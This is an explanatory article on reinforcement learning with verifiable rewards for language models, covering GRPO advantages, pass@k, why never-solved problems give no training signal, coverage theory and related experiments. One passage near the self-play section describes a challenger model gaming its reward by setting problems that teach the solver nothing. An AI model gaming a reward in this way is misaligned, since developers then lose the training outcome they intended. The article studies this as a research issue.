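# The coverage condition in reinforcement learning for language models: why the base model must already solve some problems

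## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training then makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training, after the model has learned from trillions of words of text. They often use it to improve the model at mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. Because the model itself produces the attempts that are rewarded, how much reinforcement learning can add depends on what the model already learned to do from that text.

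### What a model learns from before reinforcement learning

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It writes by picking one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and all the training described here changes those weights.

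Pretraining changes the model's weights through next-token prediction. The training program feeds the model a passage and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. The usual penalty is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 when q = 50% and 4.6 when q = 1%. Since the text supplies the right answer at every position, nobody has to label anything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

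Mid-training uses the same training signal as pretraining, but on different text. The term is used loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come afterwards), typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the word reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. The purpose of mid-training is less disputed. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a stage that strengthens chosen skills, such as mathematics and coding, while preserving general ability. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, rich in mathematics problems, code and written-out reasoning. To make one part of this data, Ettinger and colleagues started from 7,500 competition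 problems, generated 100 similar problems for each, and added Python solutions with plain-English discussion of them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with responses that the developer wants it to imitate. People or other models write these responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, now on the tokens of the response. Further imitation can stop improving a model. When Ettinger and colleagues took their fine-tuned model and trained it further on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from another developer, its performance fell.

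Developers differ in how many of these stages they complete before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by running reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model. Olmo 3 Think first went through mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, and training on pairs of better and worse responses. In both cases, "base model" means the model at the start of the reinforcement learning under discussion.

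### One training step on an arithmetic problem

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually took its reward from a second neural network, called a reward model, trained on human judgements to predict which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a program that checks the result, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program may compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, or verify a formal proof.

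Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The training program gives it to the model and samples eight complete attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In one, the model computes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adds them to get 408. In another, it adds 24 × 10 and 24 × 7 and also gets 408. In a third, it finds 340 and 68 correctly but adds them wrongly and answers 398. The other five reach wrong answers through other mistakes.

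The checker compares the final answer in each rollout with 408. Two rollouts earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm, treats these eight rollouts as a group and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, 2/8 = 0.25, from its own reward. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Some versions of GRPO also rescale the advantages.

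The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens in the two correct rollouts more probable and those in the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantages. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that every token in a response receives the same reward. The update from the rollout that ended at 398 therefore makes the correct line 17 × 20 = 340 less probable, along with the bad addition. But the same line also occurs in a successful rollout, which makes it more probable, and over many rollouts the steps that tend to lead to right answers become more probable on balance.

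The next step samples from the slightly altered model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to 65,536. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They also applied a small penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, a penalty that Ettinger and colleagues omitted.

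### Where the solution comes from

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the worked solution. Even if the model gives that solution a probability of one in a billion, the update raises the probability of each of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only the problem and a checker. The checker contains the answer, 408, but the training procedure never shows the model that number or any derivation of it. The model has to sample a solution itself before training can reinforce it.

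Reinforcement learning can train a model on problems with known answers, which are much easier to assemble than problems with full worked solutions, and the model can settle on methods that no teacher wrote down. Guo and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero partly because, they argue, human solutions often leave out the reflecting and checking that help a model reach the answer. They also credit the base model's pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code with its ability to "generate plausible solution candidates" from which reinforcement learning could select.

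### Sparse and dense rewards

The reward in the arithmetic example is sparse, meaning it comes only for full success, at the end of the attempt. The rollout that found 340 and 68 but added them incorrectly received the same reward as one that gave a nonsensical answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a drawback of using a reliable checker, which reduces each attempt to a single 1 or 0.

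A dense reward also gives credit for partial progress or for degrees of success. For 17 × 24, it might give a third of a point for each correct partial product and a third for the sum. For code, a natural dense reward is the share of tests that a program passes. Ettinger and colleagues experimented with this reward and with another that gave 1 only if the program passed every test.

Dense rewards can misdirect training because they also train the model toward outputs that earn only partial credit. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one exact film quotation. Their dense reward was higher the fewer single-character edits separated the output from the quotation. It raised a small model's success rate from about 1 in 200 to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the sparse, all-or-nothing reward.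 But when they first fine-tuned a copy of the model on the quotation, the dense reward did worse than the sparse one, probably because close approximations already earned a high reward.

### Success rates and pass@k

The success rate p is the probability that one rollout on a given problem earns the reward. Two successes in eight rollouts on 17 × 24 give an estimate of about 25% for p, though it is only a rough estimate because the sample is small.

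A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. One rollout fails with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p = 1% for a problem, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt (pass@1), 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% with ten, and 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4% with a hundred. Even with a hundred attempts, the chance of no success is more than one in three.

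Published pass@k figures usually describe a whole benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and the problems in it have different success rates. The benchmark figure is the average of the separate pass@k values. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it as 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where E means the average over problems. Putting the average p into the formula gives a different and often badly wrong number. A made-up benchmark of three problems shows how far off it can be:

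| Success rate p (equal to pass@1) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of the three: 3.7% | 24.9% | 54.8% |

A single problem with p = 3.7% would have a pass@100 of about 98%. The benchmark reaches only 55% because the pass rate on one of its problems barely rises with more attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in real data from Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased. The average over all the problems improved far more slowly, because a small fraction of them had extremely low success rates. A benchmark score can therefore be high even when the model has little practical chance of solving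 some of the problems, but reinforcement learning depends on the success rate on each training problem.

A pass@k figure cannot reliably distinguish a very small success rate p from zero. If 1,000 rollouts all fail, p may be zero or one in 10,000, and Schaeffer and colleagues had to fit a statistical distribution to estimate rates too small to measure by sampling. Pass@k can also count a mathematics rollout as a success when it reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that this risk grows with k, and that with an astronomical number of attempts, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

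### The coverage condition

Asking whether a model can solve a problem is therefore useful only if we also specify a feasible number of attempts. Under the coverage condition, a model can learn from a problem through a success-or-failure reward only if it already solves that problem often enough for a success to turn up among the attempts feasible in training. Coverage is the probability that the base model gives to successful responses, judged against that number of attempts. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally.

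The coverage condition is a claim about training signal, and for a group-based algorithm it follows almost directly from the arithmetic. If all eight rollouts on 17 × 24 fail, every reward is 0, the average is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the group provides no signal for updating the weights. In practice, Ettinger and colleagues discard groups whose rewards are all identical, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that DAPO, another RLVR algorithm, filters out problems on which no rollout succeeds. In the film-quotation experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before sparse-reward training or in 10,000 after it.

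Many discussions confuse the coverage condition with the much stronger claim that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's existing responses more frequent, so the base model limits what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that the reasoning abilities of the RLVR models they tested "originate from and are bounded by the base model", though they confine the finding to current methods. Chen and colleagues are more cautious. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for a simpler technique, drawing N responses and keeping the best. For algorithms like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that the matter is less well understood.

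Practice on problems that the model sometimes solves may raise its success rate on one that it never solved at the start, because success rates change during training and the model uses the same weights for every problem. The claim about signal therefore does not imply the ceiling. Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their base model solved one AIME problem in 3.9% of 128 samples. Training with a sparse reward raised that rate to 10.2%. Training with a dense reward, for which a second language model judged whether each attempt had reached any of five intermediate results, raised it to 92.2%.

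That is a large difference, but it comes from a single problem and a reward that the researchers built around its known solution. The base model also already solved the problem about one time in 25, so training with the dense reward started from rare successes rather than none. Clay and colleagues tested the harder case with a copy of the model that they had first trained until it never gave the correct answer. Under the dense reward, this copy earned more and more partial credit, but its rate of correct final answers stayed at 0%.

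## Why does a problem the model never solves teach it nothing?

Eight failed rollouts on 17 × 24 produce no update because GRPO scores rollouts against each other, and all eight have the same score. The same limit applies to any method that tries to raise the average of a success-or-failure reward, because the expected size of its update has the success rate p as a factor, so it is zero when p is zero.

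### The expected update shrinks with the success rate

Take a single problem, and write m(z) for the probability that the model produces the complete rollout z. The success rate is the total probability of all the rollouts that the checker accepts:

p = Σ m(z), summed over successful z.

A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has an average of p. To raise this average, training has to follow the gradient of p, written ∇p, which measures how fast p rises as each weight increases.

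The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so ∇p = Σ ∇m(z). There are far too many possible rollouts to add up, but a standard identity turns the sum into something that a program can estimate by sampling. The derivative of log m is the derivative of m divided by m, which means that ∇m(z) = m(z) ∇log m(z), and therefore

∇p = Σ m(z) ∇log m(z), summed over successful z.

The term ∇log m(z) is the change in the weights that makes rollout z more probable. Supervised fine-tuning would make the same change if the developer had supplied z as an example. Dividing m(z) by p gives the probability of z among successful rollouts only, so

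∇p = p × (the average of ∇log m(z) over successful rollouts).

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this in an equivalent form: the average on the right is the gradient of log p.

The average sets the direction of the update, toward the model's own successful rollouts, and p scales the update's size. The average cannot grow without limit to make up for a small p. A language model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. Raising one raw score by 1 changes the logarithm of any token's probability by at most 1. The average is therefore bounded for rollouts of limited length, and the update approaches zero as p does.

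A toy model with a single weight w shows how much the gradient shrinks when right answers are rare. The model gives either a right or a wrong response, and the probability of the right one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p, which is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.0099 at p = 1% and 0.0001 at p = 0.01%. Supervised fine-tuning on the right response follows the gradient of log p instead, which is 1 − p. At p = 0.01% that is 0.9999, about 10,000 times as large.

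*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares the two gradients on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The standard version has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is right about once in 1,000 tries. An image classifier trained on the correct labels improved steadily, but the same kind of classifier trained by basic reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right guess, made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of guesses per image. Before a later experiment on mazes, the researchers briefly trained their model with supervised learning so that its success rate would not start at zero.

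The result extends beyond 0/1 rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a problem is close to zero whenever the standard deviation of its reward is small, whatever the average reward. For a 0/1 reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.1 at p = 1% and 0.01 at p = 0.01%. The proof also covers PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that does not compare rollouts in groups. Adam, the usual method for setting the size of weight changes, doesn't help much. It rescales the gradient for the whole batch of problems together, so a problem with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

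### What GRPO computes from eight rollouts

In practice, a training program estimates the gradient from a handful of rollouts. The full version of GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards as well as subtracting their average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38. The update strongly reinforces the one success and mildly discourages each of the seven failures.

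If all eight fail, every numerator is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that with very large groups, the expected update would shrink only with the square root of p. The division helps much less with groups of eight, because when p is far below one in eight, almost every group that contains a success contains exactly one, and its advantage is 2.65 however small p is. The expected update is then about 2.65 × p × the average over successful rollouts, which still falls in proportion to p. The paper's algorithm weights rare successes more heavily than GRPO does, but it also makes no update on a problem when no rollout succeeds.

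A small expected update is an average over many groups. At low p, most groups contribute nothing and a few contribute a large change:

| Success rate p | Group of 8 contains a success | All 8 succeed | Mixed group, so GRPO gets a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | about 0% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | about 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% | about 0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
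| 90% | over 99.9% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

How many mixed groups a training run needs is a separate question, which depends on its budget.

The last rows of the table show that GRPO also gets no signal from most groups on very easy problems. If all eight rollouts succeed, every reward is 1, the mean is 1 and every advantage is again 0. The formula for ∇p also gives zero when p = 1. Every possible rollout then succeeds, and their probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the weights. Raising some probabilities therefore lowers others, and the average of ∇log m(z) is zero.

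Groups in which every attempt succeeds waste computation, but the model misses little by not learning from them, since it already solves the problem. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) calls them mostly harmless for this reason. All-fail groups, by contrast, occur on the problems where the model has the most left to learn.

### How common all-fail groups are in training

Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of training problems on which the model earned no reward, before and after one pass through the training data with GRPO. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with eight rollouts per problem. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and DAPO-MATH, a harder set.

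| Model size | Training problems | No reward before training | No reward after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 7 billion weights | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 1.5 billion weights | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion weights | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

The share fell in every case, but by less than six percentage points. On DAPO-MATH, more than three-quarters of the problems still gave GRPO no training signal. But these figures overstate how many problems the model cannot solve. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about 66% of the time, so it would solve many of these problems with more attempts.

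Agrawal and colleagues also trained the smaller model on only the 2,969 MATH problems where every rollout still failed after that epoch. The model then scored 20.0% on MATH-500, a separate test set, compared with 39.8% after GRPO on the ordinary training problems. Reward from the checker stayed close to zero on the hard problems.

All-fail groups were also common in *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026). With 16 rollouts per problem, a 1.5-billion-weight model failed every rollout on 33.6% of problems, and a 7-billion-weight model did so on 24.4%. (The paper's introduction gives over 35% for both.) If a third of problems give no successes, a developer must sample 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as many problems to get the same number of useful ones.

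To test whether all-fail groups are associated with worse results, Zhang and colleagues then compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. They recorded each variant's share of all-fail problems and its relative score, which is its test score divided by the better of the two. A larger share of all-fail problems was correlated with a lower relative score (r = −0.86).

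This correlation fits the mathematics but is weak evidence that all-fail groups cause lower scores. A weaker model fails every attempt on more problems and also scores lower on tests, so the correlation would appear even if all-fail groups did no harm. Because the better variant at each checkpoint has a relative score of 1 by definition, the result also depends largely on the difference between two training runs. The derivation is a much stronger reason to believe that all-fail groups teach nothing.

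### What can still change the weights

An advantage of zero removes the part of the update that comes from the reward, but the weights can still change. Some training runs, such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, also penalize the model for drifting from a reference copy. This KL penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Agrawal and colleagues point out that when every rollout fails, the penalty still pulls the model back toward the reference copy.

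That pull contains no information about how to solve the problem. If the reference copy is the base model, which never solved the problem either, there is no reason to expect that moving closer to it will produce a success. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the penalty could even make the model unlearn things on hard problems. They deduce this from the formula, not from their main training runs, which set the penalty to zero.

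A developer could also punish failures, for example by giving every wrong answer a reward of −1 and not subtracting the group average. A group of eight failed responses would then change the weights, making those responses less probable. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, objects that this only pushes probability away from the sampled failures and never toward a success.

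When training lowers the probability of wrong responses, some of that probability may move to a correct response, but it may be very little. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable score for every possible response, and a correct one has a probability of one in a million. If training eliminated wrong responses that together made up half of the total probability, softmax would spread that half over the remaining responses in proportion to their current probabilities, and the correct response would rise only to two in a million. Elimination works well on a multiple-choice question with four options, where ruling out three leaves the answer, but a proof hundreds of tokens long has too many wrong versions to rule out one at a time.

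Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this, replacing the observed success rate with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. After eight failures in eight rollouts, the estimate would be (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 10%, so each failure falls below it and receives a negative advantage. In a direct comparison, adding this estimate to GRPO raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2% and pass@8 from 58.0% to 59.4%. These gains are small and may not come from the all-fail groups, because the change also gave a signal to groups in which every rollout succeeded.

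A more important exception is progress on other problems, since the model uses the same weights for all of them. Ding argues that under standard GRPO, a problem can leave the all-fail state only if the model improves on nearby problems of intermediate difficulty until it occasionally solves the harder one.

Suppose a long calculation takes ten steps, and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. Its success rate is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, and a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If practice on shorter calculations raises the model's accuracy on each step to 80%, its success rate on the long one becomes 0.8^10, or 10.7%, and the chance of a success in a group of eight rises to about 60%, although the model never earned a reward on the long calculation during that practice.

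Real problems do not divide so neatly, and this route requires easier problems that use the same skills.

### Why AlphaZero could start from random play

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind, seem to contradict the claim that a base model must already solve some problems. AlphaZero started from random moves, with no human games to imitate. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) recounts that it reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi.

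AlphaZero met the coverage condition from its first games because it learned by self-play, in which a program plays against itself or a version of itself. Success meant beating an equally skilled opponent, which a beginner can do even while playing badly. Under the usual modern scoring, Go has almost no draws, so a player facing an equal opponent wins about 50% of the time, and eight games would include both a win and a loss 99.2% of the time. Chess and shogi allow draws, but even random players sometimes checkmate each other.

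In self-play, the opponent also improves along with the program. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of work that applies AlphaZero's methods to other problems, notes that the program always faces an opponent of comparable skill. Its success rate therefore stays about halfway between always losing and always winning, where the learning signal is strongest.

In self-play, a weak model faces an equally weak opponent, so it can still win about half its games. A proof checker applies the same standard however weak the model is, and two equally bad attempts both score 0. If the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a valid proof, nothing about the task brings that chance closer to 50%.

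The Rubik's Cube illustrates the problem outside language models. It has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, and only the solved one earns a reward. In *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018) warn that a standard reinforcement learning program starting from random positions might never solve the cube and so never receive a learning signal. They contrast this with Go, chess and shogi, where a reward always arrives at the end of the game.

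McAleer and colleagues trained a program to solve the Rubik's Cube without human solutions by starting from the solved cube and scrambling it with random moves. Some training positions were then only a move or so from the goal, where even a shallow search could find the reward, and the program could extend what it learned there to positions further away. With the help of a search procedure, the trained program solved all 640 fully scrambled test cubes. The method depends on knowing the solved position in advance and being able to work backwards from it, whereas the finished proof of an unproved theorem is not yet known.

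Researchers have also tried to recreate wins and losses in single-player tasks. Ranked Reward gives the program +1 if it beats a chosen percentile of its own recent scores and −1 if it does not. *Beyond Games* calls this self-competition, to distinguish it from true self-play. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies Ranked Reward to a pencil-and-paper puzzle scored by the number of moves made, and reports a result very close to the human record. But even a poor player of this puzzle gets a score to improve on. If every past attempt at a proof scored 0, a new attempt that also scores 0 is no better or worse than the rest.

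In a closer equivalent for language models, one model, the challenger, sets problems for another, the solver. The challenger can supply problems of suitable difficulty, but it can also earn reward by setting problems that teach the solver nothing worth knowing. Go avoids this because its rules define winning, and playing to win is the skill the developer wants. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent challenger has several dominant strategies for earning reward this way, and that progress stops once it uses one. The paper recommends tying the problems closely to real material and limiting self-play.

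## How often must the base model succeed before training works?

At a success rate of 0.1%, GRPO can learn from fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts, but a long enough training run would still contain many usable groups. So no single success rate separates learnable problems from unlearnable ones. Theorists have proved how many samples certain methods need, and other researchers have set the base model's success rate themselves and recorded which training runs worked.

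### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues measure coverage by comparing the model with a reference source of responses, such as the text it learned from. Write d(z) for the probability that the source gives response z to a problem, and m(z) for the probability that the model does. The ratio d(z)/m(z) is then how many times rarer the response is in the model than in the source. The coverage profile is the share of the source's responses that are at least N times rarer in the model:

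Cov_N = the probability that d(z)/m(z) ≥ N, for a random problem and a response z sampled from the source.

Despite the name, a low value means good coverage. Suppose textbooks solve an equation by factoring 60% of the time, by the quadratic formula 30% of the time and by a graphical argument 10% of the time. The model uses these methods 30%, 3% and 0.01% of the time, and otherwise gets the equation wrong. If we count each method as one response, the ratios of textbook frequency to model frequency are 2, 10 and 1,000. Cov_5 is therefore 40%, Cov_100 is 10% and Cov_2000 is zero.

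N corresponds to a number of attempts. If only the graphical argument earned the reward, the textbooks' success rate would be 10%. The model would need about 1,000 attempts to match that rate, since 1 − 0.9999^1,000 = 9.5%. This idea underlies the theorem that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that with about N draws, the success rate of best-of-N falls short of the source's by an amount proportional to Cov_N.

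The source does not have to be right every time. If a tenth of its responses are correct and the model misses 1% of all the source's responses at the level N/10, best-of-N with about N draws has an error of about 10%.

Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy instead. For a whole response, this is the penalty −log q from next-token prediction, added up over the tokens and averaged over the source's responses. Part of it is unavoidable, because even a perfect model could not predict every token. The rest is the KL divergence, which here is the average of log(d(z)/m(z)) over responses from the source. Chen and colleagues show that a low KL divergence guarantees good coverage. For N greater than e (about 2.72),

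Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

Ignoring constant factors, a developer who accepts a given error therefore needs at most about N = exp(KL/error) attempts. With a KL divergence of 2 and an accepted error of 25%, that is e^8, or about 3,000. But the divergence adds up over tokens, so if the response were ten times as long and the model equally inaccurate on each token, the divergence would be 20 and the formula would give e^80, or about 5.5 × 10^34 attempts. If real models needed that many, reinforcement learning on long derivations would be infeasible.

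### Why coverage can be good when cross-entropy is poor

The formula is often far too pessimistic, because a few badly covered responses can make an average large. Suppose a source answers "yes" 999 times in 1,000 and "no" once. A sample of 500 training examples has a 61% chance of containing no "no", and the model that best fits such a sample gives "no" a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the source is infinite, but its Cov_N is only 0.1%, however large N is.

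Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, which they trained to find paths through graphs. In 94% of the graphs only one path was valid, and the models learned these quickly. In another 5%, many paths were valid, and the source's rule for choosing among them was too difficult for the models to learn. As the researchers lengthened the paths from 8 intermediate steps to 24, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion, while the coverage profile stayed the same. The longer paths increased the divergence on the difficult graphs, but those graphs were still only 5% of the problems.

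Next-token prediction also favours good coverage directly. If the model makes a training example at least N times rarer than the source does, its penalty on that example is at least log N higher than the source's. A model with many such examples cannot have the lowest total penalty. From this, Chen and colleagues derive a bound on Cov_N that does not explicitly depend on the length of the response. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the source exactly, and the bound helps with a task only if the source contains successful responses to it.

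Lower cross-entropy can come with worse coverage. In a second graph experiment, the source followed one rule on 90% of problems and the opposite rule on the other 10%, and the model could not tell the two kinds of problem apart. Midway through training, it covered both rules well. Further training reduced the KL divergence by favouring the common rule, and pass@N for large N fell. Choosing the version with the lowest cross-entropy would therefore have given a worse starting point for sampling many attempts.

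Researchers usually cannot calculate the coverage profile of a real language model because they do not know the source's probabilities. The profile is also stricter than many tasks require. It concerns complete responses, while a checker that compares final answers accepts any derivation that ends in the right number.

Unlike best-of-N, which draws every attempt from one fixed model, reinforcement learning changes the model between attempts. Chen and colleagues leave open what minimal conditions reinforcement learning requires.

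### Why a cleverer search still needs many samples

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on finding successes by chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, show that a more deliberate search only partly removes the need for coverage. They count the responses an algorithm samples from the model separately from those it sends to a checker or a person for a score.

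The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between a response's probability in the ideal trained model and its probability in the base model. The ideal model has the highest average reward after subtracting a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Informally, the coefficient is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward appears by chance.

The number of scores need not grow with this coefficient. The XPO algorithm, which adds an exploration bonus to its training objective, needs a moderate number of scores even when coverage is poor. But Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, that XPO cannot run efficiently even on the simplified models they study.

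They also prove that any algorithm in their framework must draw roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, unless it scores a sizeable share of all possible responses. This holds even if the algorithm can sample from the model at any setting of its weights. In the proof, a single hidden response earns the high reward, and the base model rarely produces it. The algorithm can either sample from the base model until that response appears or try one setting of the weights after another, which takes time exponential in the number of adjustable weights.

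The KL penalty caps the coefficient by limiting how far the ideal model can move from the base model. With a maximum reward of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal model can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. A response that starts at one in a billion would still have a probability below one in 45,000.

Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the lower bound. It draws many responses from the base model but obtains a score for a response only when it differs enough from those already scored. Poor coverage then increases computing time but not the number of human judgements or slow proof checks.

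Exploring a response in steps could reduce the number of samples much further. If the ideal model makes the right token twice as likely as the base model does at each of 100 positions, the ratio for the whole response is 2^100, or about 10^30, but the ratio at each position is only 2. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that returns to partly written responses and explores from there, so the computation it needs depends on the ratio at each position. Their result holds only if the ideal choice of next token is a simple function of features that the model already computes. All their results concern models in which training changes only the last layer, and they leave efficient exploration in full neural networks as an open problem.

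### Counting successful groups in a puzzle world

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes ordinary reinforcement learning needs before it starts to work, which a lower bound on samples does not establish. They had written the models' entire training text themselves, so they knew exactly how often each action appeared in it.

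The text consisted of nine million short puzzle games. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works four times in five. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure looks the same. If 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after two failures with the key is

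0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%,

and the hammer has become the better bet. The test used nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool, and 30 more rules appeared in the games as background.

The researchers varied how often the training games showed a player switching tools after two failures, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They trained small language models, most with 10.7 million weights, on these games, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves. A standard run had 102,400 attempts.

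The model learned to switch tools on all nine rules in 53 of 210 runs, on none in 138, and on only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on the other rules had taught it a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. In this experiment, the base model had to succeed often enough at a shared skill, but not on every problem that used it.

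The expected number of successful groups, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches tools in time and wins. If a single attempt at a problem does this with probability q, a group of G attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)^G, which is the formula for pass@k with G in place of k. Adding up this probability over every group in the run gives the expected number of successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to 400 runs and found that the chance of learning was 10% at about 10 expected successful groups, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80.

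The same number of attempts works better in small groups because there are more groups in which a win can occur. With groups of 4, a standard run covers 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of which have a changed lock. With groups of 256, it covers 400 problems, about 20 of which have a changed lock, so the run would fall short of 35 winning groups even if all 20 had a win. When the switch was most common in the training games, 9 of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times each, which also meant eight times as many attempts, all 10 runs learned it.

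The rarest switches at first seemed impossible to learn. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training reduced the model's already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because the key still usually worked and kept earning rewards.

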